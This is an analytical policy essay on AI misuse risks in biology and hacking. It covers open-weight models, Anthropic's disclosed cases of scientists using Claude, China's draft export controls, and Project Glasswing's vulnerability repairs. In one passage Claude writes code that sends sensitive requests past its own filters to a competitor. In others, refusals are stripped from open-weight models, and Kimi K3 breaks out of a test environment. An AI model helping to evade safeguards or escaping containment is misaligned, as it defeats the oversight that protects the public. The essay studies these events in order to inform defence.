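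American companies publish weights too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the effect of Beam, the company's first open-weight model, on biological weapons risk as limited. Beam refused or steered away from 88.9 per cent of harmful requests across all subjects and answered 81.5 per cent of harmless ones, but a user could remove its refusals, as with any other open-weight model. Reflection AI considers Beam competitive with GLM-5.2, so an attacker would gain little by switching from GLM-5.2 to Beam.

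### Models trained on biological data

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can predict how a change to a gene will affect an organism, or propose a protein with a desired property. They would be of little use to the novices in the trial, who struggled with basic laboratory work, but they could help experts design something new. Many are small enough to run on modest hardware, and research groups usually publish them so that others can check and extend the work.

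In a 2025 count of more than 360 biological models, Epoch AI found safeguards against misuse in only about 3 per cent. Many of the rest probably could not contribute to a weapon, so this figure overstates the problem.

The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, published Evo 2 in 2025. Its developers trained the model on DNA from organisms across the tree of life but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Later research indicates that further training can restore some of the capability the exclusion removed.

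People can also use a specialised model and a general one together, which weakens the distinction between what novices and experts can do. A chatbot that can run scientific software might let someone with moderate training use a tool like Evo 2 without fully understanding it. For some requests, the chatbot's refusals would then be the only obstacle, and an open-weight chatbot can be made without them.

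### What Anthropic could see

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of people using Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It knew of no earlier public disclosure of this kind by a private company. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application was for research at a military institute into making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. Although the same research could help with vaccines, the blocked request led Anthropic to investigate. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it.

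The platform's developers noticed that their customers disliked refusals, so they built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the platform, warned the other AI companies affected and informed governments. The operator was back within days. A later version of the software passed its tests only if dangerous biology prompts did not reach Claude. Claude wrote much of that code, because the developers presented it as a way to avoid unnecessary refusals.

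This is a clear example of users changing models because of safeguards, which the hacking cases lacked. It also undermines the hope that biologists will stay with Claude because they do not know how to set up anything else. The software switched models for the scientists on the platform, so they did not have to compare or install any, and *k* in the formula u = c − k was close to zero.

Anthropic does not say whether the competitor's model was open-weight, so it is unclear whether any other company could have seen those requests.

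In the second case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used Sonnet 4, and moved to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. Anthropic estimates that these older, weaker models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The filters did not stop the research, but they removed the extra help that a better model would have given, as the substitution argument predicts. Because Sonnet 4 was a closed model, Anthropic could also end this user's access to it by retiring it.

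The other three cases mostly got past the filters. In one, a reseller's account served more than a dozen customers, and one of them used Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the research aimed to weaken a virus. Two more researchers used Claude in work on venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. One of them asked Claude to describe the substances only vaguely in progress reports for a national research programme. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe, and this work fell outside that category.

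A filter cannot determine a scientist's intentions from a technical question. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to people it has vetted. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot limit access in this way.

Monitoring also had gaps on Anthropic's own service. The platform in the first case reached Claude partly through an arrangement under which nobody kept the contents of requests. And suspicious activity is hard to pick out. When Anthropic searched 30 days of use linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Still, Anthropic learned of programmes that governments might not have known about. If the same scientists had run GLM-5.2 in their own laboratories, there would have been no blocked request to prompt an investigation.

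### Checking the DNA orders

An attacker still needs biological material whichever model he consults, and most laboratories buy custom DNA from a supplier rather than make it. Suppliers can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and by checking who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from Opus 5.5, a private copy of GLM-5.3 or a textbook. Hong and colleagues gave their trial participants the DNA they needed, so a novice outside the trial would also face this obstacle.

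Much of the gene synthesis industry screens orders voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, has put its members' share of the world market at around 80 per cent. An attacker whom one supplier turns away can try another, so screening has the same weakness as safeguards on a single model unless nearly all suppliers take part.

Governments have been slow to close this gap. The US government's 2024 framework required researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen, but did not bind private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. British guidance from October 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding obligations in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needed approval from the European Parliament and member states.

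Screening also recognises known threats better than new ones, because it looks for similarity to sequences on a list. It is therefore a good defence against the weapons covered by the threshold that Anthropic thinks Opus 5.5 has reached, but a weaker one against the novel weapons covered by the higher threshold. Suppliers can update their lists and software, and an update protects even against people who downloaded a model years earlier. Buyers with machines that make DNA in their own laboratories could bypass the suppliers, unless manufacturers build screening into the machines.

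## China's draft export controls and the dispute over open weights

Screening DNA orders can stop an attacker who already has a capable model, but governments could also intervene earlier by controlling which models companies release. China, home to Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, moved toward such controls on October 16, 2026, when its commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48. The announcement proposes additions to a catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In recent years, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), Beijing has mostly used the catalogue for rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where China dominates world production.

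### Which tools and models the draft covers

The draft lists 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Companies could not export six of the AI technologies and would need a licence to export the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

The bans cover AI that helps carry out network attacks and AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it. Their conditions concern critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, so a tool that is only good for defrauding small businesses might escape the ban. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that China would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. AI that helps people find software flaws would need only a licence, because defenders use it too. Tencent made much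 the same distinction when it trained Hy4, and it is no easier to maintain in law than in training.

According to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), the draft would also prohibit the export of certain techniques for genetically modifying pathogens, and its exceptions for commercial drug development would not apply to them.

Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of any large language model that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the world's top ten. The core technology includes the weights, the source code and the methods that make training efficient. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the rule as applying to large models trained on "important data", but Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat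 such data as a separate reason for requiring a licence.

No Chinese model is known to have reached the first threshold. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese model took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Only four Chinese models had passed the second threshold by October 20, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The third can be read very broadly, because the draft doesn't say which ranking to use and counts performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety and training efficiency separately. A model could qualify by ranking tenth in any one of these.

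A model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. GLM-5.3 is well under half the limit of 2 trillion weights, and the further training that made it so much better at hacking added no weights. The DeepSeek Flash models that dominate on attackers' ARTEX servers are small and cheap. Only the top-ten condition could cover such models. Developers can also design a model to stay just below the size limit.

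### Publishing weights as an export

China would treat publishing a restricted model as an export but would license it automatically. In answers to journalists, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry says that companies could in effect export as soon as they report the export. The rules would not cover technology that is already public. They also would not cover access through an API, an app or a website, because the user never receives the model.

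Oddly, the draft controls would be stricter about giving weights to a customer the developer can identify than about publishing them openly. If a bank in Singapore wanted a private copy of a model with 3 trillion weights, the developer would need an ordinary licence, which the authorities could refuse. It would need only an automatic licence to put the same weights on Hugging Face, where the bank and everyone else could download them.

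That is backwards as a defence against misuse but makes more sense as industrial policy. According to ChinaTalk, the controls on leading models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, while the controls on hacking tools are among those concerned with state security. The ministry also says it wants to encourage open-source AI. It does not explain in its answers whether a company could publish a banned attack tool, though an automatic licence for something prohibited would make little sense.

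The licensing rules are still a proposal. Public comment closed on November 15, and Ding and Anderson still called them a draft two days later. But one part took effect immediately, and since October 16 companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports already under way. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a report from a state broadcaster's social media account that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had both registered and gone on to publish.

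In the short run, the draft may speed up some releases. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to publish models above the thresholds before the rules become final, because the rules would not apply to weights that are already public. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, during the consultation, but it had promised that date beforehand, so the draft may not have sped up this release.

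### Did the draft change what developers did?

Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model private, while Moonshot and Tencent reduced the hacking ability of theirs. Ding and Anderson describe these moves as following the draft controls. The moves did come later, but Ding and Anderson cite no explanation from Alibaba for its decision.

The timing doesn't clearly show whether the draft prompted the developers' precautions. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the draft came out, probably too soon to have filtered the training material in response. But the ministry says it had consulted leading companies beforehand, so Moonshot may have known what was coming. Z.ai had reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in August, two months before the draft.

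Developers had other reasons for caution. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack anyone else's website. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would become capable enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do harm. An official at China's top economic planning agency said the same month that it was speeding up new safety standards for developers.

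Alibaba may also have withheld the weights to make money. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese companies have won users around the world by publishing weights, but have given up revenue. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion weights, which will be expensive to train. Keeping such a model private lets a company charge everyone who uses it. The draft gave Alibaba little legal reason to withhold the weights, since publishing them would have earned an automatic licence. I would therefore want better evidence before attributing its decision to the draft, though unwritten political pressure could have contributed.

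Whatever the reason for it, withholding a model's weights does more to limit misuse than reducing its hacking skill. Because the weights of Alibaba's new flagship model are withheld, attackers can use it only through a service whose operator can monitor and ban them.

### Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act applies to models offered in the EU wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest Chinese models are at about twice the European threshold but far below the Chinese one. Kimi K2.5, at an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, would be below both, although the European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk.

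Developers who publish their weights under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. If it does, they must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, as they would for a closed model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who do not comply. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though this would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

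American federal law sets no general conditions for publishing weights. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that the government can restrict a closed model by letter, but US export rules generally don't cover information that is already public. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the export of unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the government rescinded it that May. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold.

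| | Models covered | What the developer must do | Can it publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (draft) | At least 10²⁶ operations, at least 2 trillion weights, or in a global top ten | Get an export licence | Yes, with an automatic licence |
| European Union | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Yes, if it meets these duties |
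| United States (federal) | No general threshold | No general duty before publication | Yes |
| California | Above 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | Yes |

None of these governments forbids publishing a capable language model as such. The European rules come closest to addressing misuse, because they require a developer to consider, before releasing a model, what people could do with it. A developer that takes this seriously might filter the training data or test how harmful the model becomes when retrained for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But a company with no business in Europe may decide that it is unlikely to have to pay a fine, and Europeans could still download its model from a server elsewhere.

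### The July letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. In their letter, quoted by CBS News, the companies conceded "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models "broaden defensive capability" and help people find and repair flaws. They wrote that if attackers have advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities".

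Anthropic did not sign. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He thought it "at least as likely" that they would have the opposite effect, CBS News reports.

The July break-in at Hugging Face supports the companies' argument that open weights help defenders, because the investigators turned to open-weight models after closed ones had blocked their work. But it does not show that everyone must have the weights. With a quick way to vet Hugging Face, Anthropic or OpenAI could have given it a model with fewer filters. Open weights are more valuable to defenders who would never pass such vetting, such as a volunteer who maintains a small program or a company in a country that American providers do not serve.

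Both sides are partly right about safeguards. *TamperBench* and *Deep Ignorance* both depended on researchers being able to retrain models freely, and without such work nobody would know how well a safeguard resists an attacker who has the weights. But *TamperBench* found that all 21 models could be made to comply with harmful requests. Open weights make safeguards easier to study but much harder to keep in place, so Amodei's doubt is better founded if the aim is lasting protection.

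Both sides also have money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open-weight models, Microsoft and Google rent out computers to run them on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with them.

Another argument against restricting open weights is that it would send users to foreign models with weaker safeguards. If the US government stopped OpenAI and Reflection AI from publishing weights, a business that needed a private model would probably choose a Chinese one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more readily than American models did, though it tested the American models with their filters on. Restriction might therefore make it easier for casual misusers to get harmful answers.

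The argument is persuasive when applied to honest users and people who would give up after a refusal. It applies much less to skilled attackers, who can remove the refusals from an American open-weight model too. It also assumes that foreign models will remain available. If Alibaba's decision became normal in China, an American restriction would send fewer people abroad, and Chinese officials could argue that their own restrictions would drive users to American open-weight models.

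### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can release a model in stages instead of keeping it closed forever or publishing it at once. They can first give it to vetted defenders, then offer it to the public through a monitored service, and publish the weights only after some months. Z.ai did a very short version of this with GLM-5.3, and Tencent planned to publish Hy4's weights after its launch.

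The benefit depends on other developers. Let *t* be the date on which a developer has a model with some dangerous ability and *h* the time it waits before publishing the weights. Attackers can download that ability at the earliest date any developer allows:

date = minᵢ (tᵢ + hᵢ)

In an invented example, one company has such a model in March and waits six months, until September, to publish it. A second company has one in May and publishes it immediately, so attackers are delayed by only two months. If the second company also waited six months, it would publish in November. Attackers would then have to wait for the first company's release in September, and defenders would get the full six months.

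The same formula applies to a national rule, which can raise *h* only for the developers it covers. If the rule applies only to new releases, an attacker keeps his copy of the best open-weight model of 2025, but the rule can change how soon he gets a better one.

| Proposal | What changes for an attacker who holds last year's best open-weight model |
|---|---|
| China's draft | He can still download new Chinese models that developers publish, but new attack tools may be harder to get from China |
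| EU duties | His next model may come later and know less about weapons, if the developer complies |
| A ban on publishing in one country | He gets his next model from another country |
| No restrictions, as the 70 companies prefer | He upgrades as soon as anyone publishes, and so do defenders |
| Release in stages | He waits longer, provided that all developers with comparable models wait |

A delay helps most against hacking, because a company that uses the time to fix its software and replace its passwords becomes harder to hack with a 2025 model. It does not help against abusive images, which old models can already produce well enough.

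### What an agreement would need

An agreement on release dates would have to include every country with a developer close to the best open-weight models, because a single developer outside it could release first and set the date for everyone. For now, that means at least China and the United States. They would also have to agree on which abilities justify waiting and how to test for them. The size thresholds in existing laws are easy to check, but they would not have covered GLM-5.3. Testing would need to include retraining, because a base model that looks harmless at release may become dangerous after a few more months of training, as GLM-5.2 did.

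Compliance would be easier to check than in many other agreements on AI, because anyone can see when a company publishes a model, whereas a government can train one in secret. The parties would still need a way to deal with anonymous leaks, like the one that put Llama on 4chan, and hosts such as Hugging Face would have to refuse the files.

Neither China nor the United States has an obvious reason to accept a waiting period for open-weight models. Open weights have given Chinese companies users and influence abroad, and China's Commerce Ministry promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. In the United States, the companies behind the July letter would resist a waiting period that applied to their own models.

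After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced on September 25, 2026, that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. KSL says the channel is for incidents that could threaten national security. The channel does not limit what either country's developers may publish.

The stated interests of China and the United States overlap most where the attacker is not a state. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* describes the ministry's concern as attack technology reaching "non-state actors or malicious entities". The export rules would not stop a Chinese intelligence service from using DeepSeek at home, and Vapor Panda began its campaign the day after the draft appeared. Charles Li of TeamT5 thinks Beijing increasingly sees AI's hacking ability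 as a strategic asset, which would be a reason both to keep it from foreigners and to use it. American agencies presumably value the same ability.

Cooperation is more promising against a criminal gang. If the gang rented DeepSeek from a Chinese hosting company to attack American hospitals, Washington could report the attack through the channel and Beijing could have the account closed. If the gang ran its own copy, Beijing would have to find the gang or its computers.

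## Project Glasswing: preparing defenders before a capability spreads

When a criminal gang runs its own copy of a model, its likely victims can still prepare, for example by fixing their software before the gang has a model good enough to find the flaws. Safeguards on closed models give these potential victims some time to do this.

### The adaptation buffer

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. She doubts that governments can indefinitely keep a dangerous capability from spreading. Training the most advanced model takes so much computing power that a government might be able to track everyone who does it. But a terrorist needs only a model that can do one thing, such as help a novice break into a power grid. Once somebody has built the first such model, the cost of building another falls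 quickly.

She asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch a few large stockpiles, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She expects permanent controls on AI to become more intrusive and less effective in the same way.

On Toner's account, the buffer starts when experts can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it:

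buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast

The buffer can therefore be longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models. Developers can lengthen it by waiting to publish weights, and researchers can do so by forecasting better. An early forecast matters most in biology, where a lag of a few months is too short to develop a vaccine. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She suggested using it to stockpile protective equipment, develop drugs that work against many viruses, and screen DNA orders.

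She admits the buffer may be too short, for instance if someone finds a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking. Z.ai did roughly this when it trained GLM-5.2 further to produce GLM-5.3.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, as well as limiting its spread. It distinguishes measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. Whichever model a ransomware gang uses against a hospital, arresting the gang beforehand would avoid the attack, patching the hospital's software would defend against it, and restoring patient records from a backup would remedy some of the damage.

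### Who got early access

Anthropic put the defensive part of this strategy into practice on April 7, 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, instead of releasing it to the public, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic warned that hacking skills like the model's would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

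The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the launch, which lengthened their head start.

Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June. RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries* mentions NATO, Samsung and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and says the expanded group covers power, water and healthcare.

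Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Repairing flaws soon proved harder than finding them, and this split would have made more sense if the opposite had been true.

### How many flaws got repaired

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times larger. The figure does not show how many flaws were repaired. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly repair their own products, so outsiders cannot check most of the count.

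One partner, Mozilla, reported finding and fixing 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Progress is easier to follow for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the results, with the following figures for November 2.

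| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| Patch installed by most users | Unknown |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once a fix is available, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed it.

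There were far fewer patches than possible flaws when GLM-5.3, a comparable open-weight model, was released. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 patches on May 22. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the counts closest to the release of the model's weights, 421 patches and 26,153 possible flaws. These figures apparently come from the dashboard's August 26 update, one day after the release.

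Between then and November 2, maintainers patched another 208 flaws, or about three a day, while Claude models found 11,813 more possible ones. At that rate, the 4,458 reported but unpatched flaws would take about four years to clear. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong or trivial, and others describe flaws that somebody has already fixed without telling Anthropic.

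Patrick Garrity's later count of 217 fixes, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is much lower. It comes from Anthropic's ledger, a separate list of individual flaws. The ledger omits details until a disclosure period ends, so fixes probably take longer to appear there. The 629 figure is the better estimate of repairs, but both numbers are small.

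Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws he could trace to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be partly right, but attackers never use most known flaws, and the project aims to repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

### Why repairs are slow

Somebody has to check that each reported flaw is real before a maintainer spends time on it. In October, Anthropic admitted that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). By then, the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand.

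Anthropic responded by letting maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. This gets reports out faster but leaves the checking to maintainers, who often work unpaid. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. He had analysed 34 of them by November 6 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity.

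Anthropic's published accuracy rate of 94.2 per cent covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, so curl's experience does not contradict it. But the rate also counts duplicates and flaws that a maintainer does not intend to fix, which makes it a poor estimate of how many reports lead to safer software.

According to Techzine, serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch in May, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, 75 had a patch. An average based on finished repairs would leave out the flaws still waiting for a patch, so two weeks is probably too short an estimate for planning.

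Companies repairing their own code seem to move faster, since they don't have to persuade an outside volunteer to accept the change. Techzine reports that customers of Claude Security, a product built on Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them and distributing the repaired software.

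### The arithmetic of preparation time

Defenders must find a flaw, repair it and install the repair before attackers get a model that can exploit it. If these steps take *d*, *r* and *i* days, and the lag is *L* days, defenders finish in time only if

d + r + i ≤ L

In an invented example, 900 companies use a program with a serious flaw. Its makers get access to a restricted model on day 0 and take 30 days to find the flaw and another 60 to repair it. They publish the patch on day 90, and the companies install it over the next 90 days, at a rate of 10 companies a day. The whole process takes

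30 + 60 + 90 = 180 days

An open-weight model that can find and exploit the flaw appears on day 140, matching the interval between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. By then 500 companies have installed the patch and 400 have not. Those 400 stay exposed for another 20 days on average, and the slowest for 40.

| What changes in the example | Companies without the patch when the open-weight model appears |
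|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 |
| The makers find the flaw in 1 day instead of 30 | 110 |
| All the companies install the patch within 45 days | 0 |
| The lag is 210 days | 0 |
| The lag is 100 days | 800 |
| The lag is 70 days | 900, because no patch exists yet |

A model such as Mythos Preview mainly speeds up discovery, and in the example even near-instant discovery leaves 110 companies exposed. Installing updates faster protects all of them. Companies can prepare to do this by listing the software they run and practising updates before anyone finds a flaw, so Toner's early forecast could help even when the lag is short.

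Real installation times may be no shorter than the invented ones. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported a Moody's finding that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers already exploit.

The last three rows of the table show how much the plan depends on the lag. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, UK AISI's estimate for hacking, the result could be anything from a partial failure to a comfortable success. Defenders also do not know the lag in advance, so in April nobody could have told the 900 companies that their deadline was day 140.

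The example also assumes that defenders find every flaw the attacker's model will find. If they miss one, all 900 companies are exposed to it on day 140, no matter how quickly they install other patches.

The security writer Bruce Schneier questions whether other models lagged far enough behind Mythos Preview to give defenders much time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denies that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. He may be partly right about finding flaws, since models' CyberGym scores were close together by August. But open-weight models did lag in exploiting flaws, as none had taken over a target on ExploitBench before GLM-5.3. Restricting Mythos Preview may therefore have delayed working attacks more than the discovery of flaws.

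### Systems that nobody updates

Suppose another 100 companies use the same program but never install updates. On day 140, half of all 1,000 companies are unprotected. After day 180, only these 100 are unprotected, and they stay that way even if the lag is several years.

A system can stay unpatched because a factory can't stop a machine, a medical device's maker has gone out of business, or an owner doesn't know which software a product contains. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker run a fake website that passed as a bank's. wolfSSL's maintainers have patched it, but device makers still have to add the patched library to their products and owners have to install the update, so an old device may never get the fix.

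For such systems, defenders need measures that work without a patch, such as replacing the device, disconnecting it from the internet, or restricting which computers can reach it. Backups help if an attack still succeeds. A patch also would not have kept Vapor Panda out of the Greek network, because the group used old authentication keys that nobody had replaced.

### When a patch reveals the flaw

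A patch can also help an attacker, who can compare the program before and after the repair to see which lines changed and work out what the flaw was. This is much easier than searching the whole program for an unknown flaw, so a weaker model may be able to do it.

Epoch AI tested this with GLM-5.3 and Firefox, whose developers add repairs to its public source code before users receive them in an update. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the model turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Mozilla had been one of Project Glasswing's fastest partners, so even an organisation that repairs flaws quickly can leave its users exposed for a time.

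In the invented example, attackers might then be able to strike from day 90, when the patch is released and none of the 900 companies has installed it. The remaining 50 days of the lag would protect companies only from attackers who could not use the patch to find the flaw and exploit it.

Anthropic tries to limit this risk by waiting to publish details. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* describes a policy that normally gives maintainers 90 days and includes a 45-day wait after a patch. The wait keeps Anthropic's explanation of the flaw private, but when the code is public, anyone can still see what changed. Developers would reduce the risk more by shipping the update as soon as they publish the repair and installing it automatically where they can.

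### Who gets protected first

Anthropic chose partners whose software many people use, which is reasonable when time is short. A fix to Linux protects a school in Malawi as well as a bank in New York, if both install it. But the bank has staff to install it and may also have access to a model that can search its private software for flaws, while the school probably has neither.

CX Today reports that the restrictions frustrated even some large financial institutions in Britain and elsewhere. Japanese banks reportedly got access later, after the country's finance minister set up a task force on the threat. A poorer country with less influence in Washington or San Francisco might have waited longer. The June expansion reached only 15 countries.

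Early access also creates work for organisations without it. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warned in April that security teams would struggle with a surge of patches and that attackers would "gain disproportionate benefit", according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). A small company that can install only ten patches a month needs to know which ten are urgent. Moussouris, a specialist in handling reports of software flaws, describes a clearinghouse the White House launched in July to help set these priorities for open-source software and critical infrastructure.

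### Defenders whom the safeguards blocked

Defenders outside such programmes can use only the public versions of closed models, whose safeguards can hinder their work. CBS News reported that after the July break-in, Hugging Face's investigators tried to reverse-engineer the attack with closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they turned to open-weight models.

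Such a request contains the same malicious code whether a victim or an attacker sends it, so tightening the filter would block more investigators and loosening it would help more attackers. An attacker who is refused can take his time switching to an open-weight model, but a victim has to find a replacement while intruders may still be in the network.

Tse and colleagues note that in an emergency, defenders can also adapt open-weight models and run them on their own computers, without depending on a few closed providers. These are good reasons for defenders to have a capable open-weight model ready before an attack, but weaker reasons to publish every new model immediately, because Hugging Face managed with models that were already available.

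Developers of closed models have responded with trusted-access programmes, which check who a customer is and then relax the safeguards for that customer. On October 6, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program and, as CNA reports, divided access into three levels.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware and similar work | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
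| Red Team | The same, plus authorised attacks to test security | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Testing power grids, flight systems, transfers between banks and other safety-critical systems, with the fewest restrictions | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government |

All three include Mythos 5.1, so a volunteer maintainer can now apply for a kind of model that only selected partners had in April. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. According to the website Anti-Abuse, it gives defenders access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised hacking model.

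The Defense level covers the work Claude refused to do for Hugging Face. It would help in a similar attack only if the victim had already joined, or if Anthropic could approve an application within hours. Most small organisations will not think of applying until somebody has attacked them. Criminals already steal ordinary keys to AI services, and trusted access gives them a reason to steal verified customers' accounts too. But Anthropic can monitor a verified account and close it.

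A foreign company may hesitate to join a programme in which the US government helps decide who gets the highest level of access.
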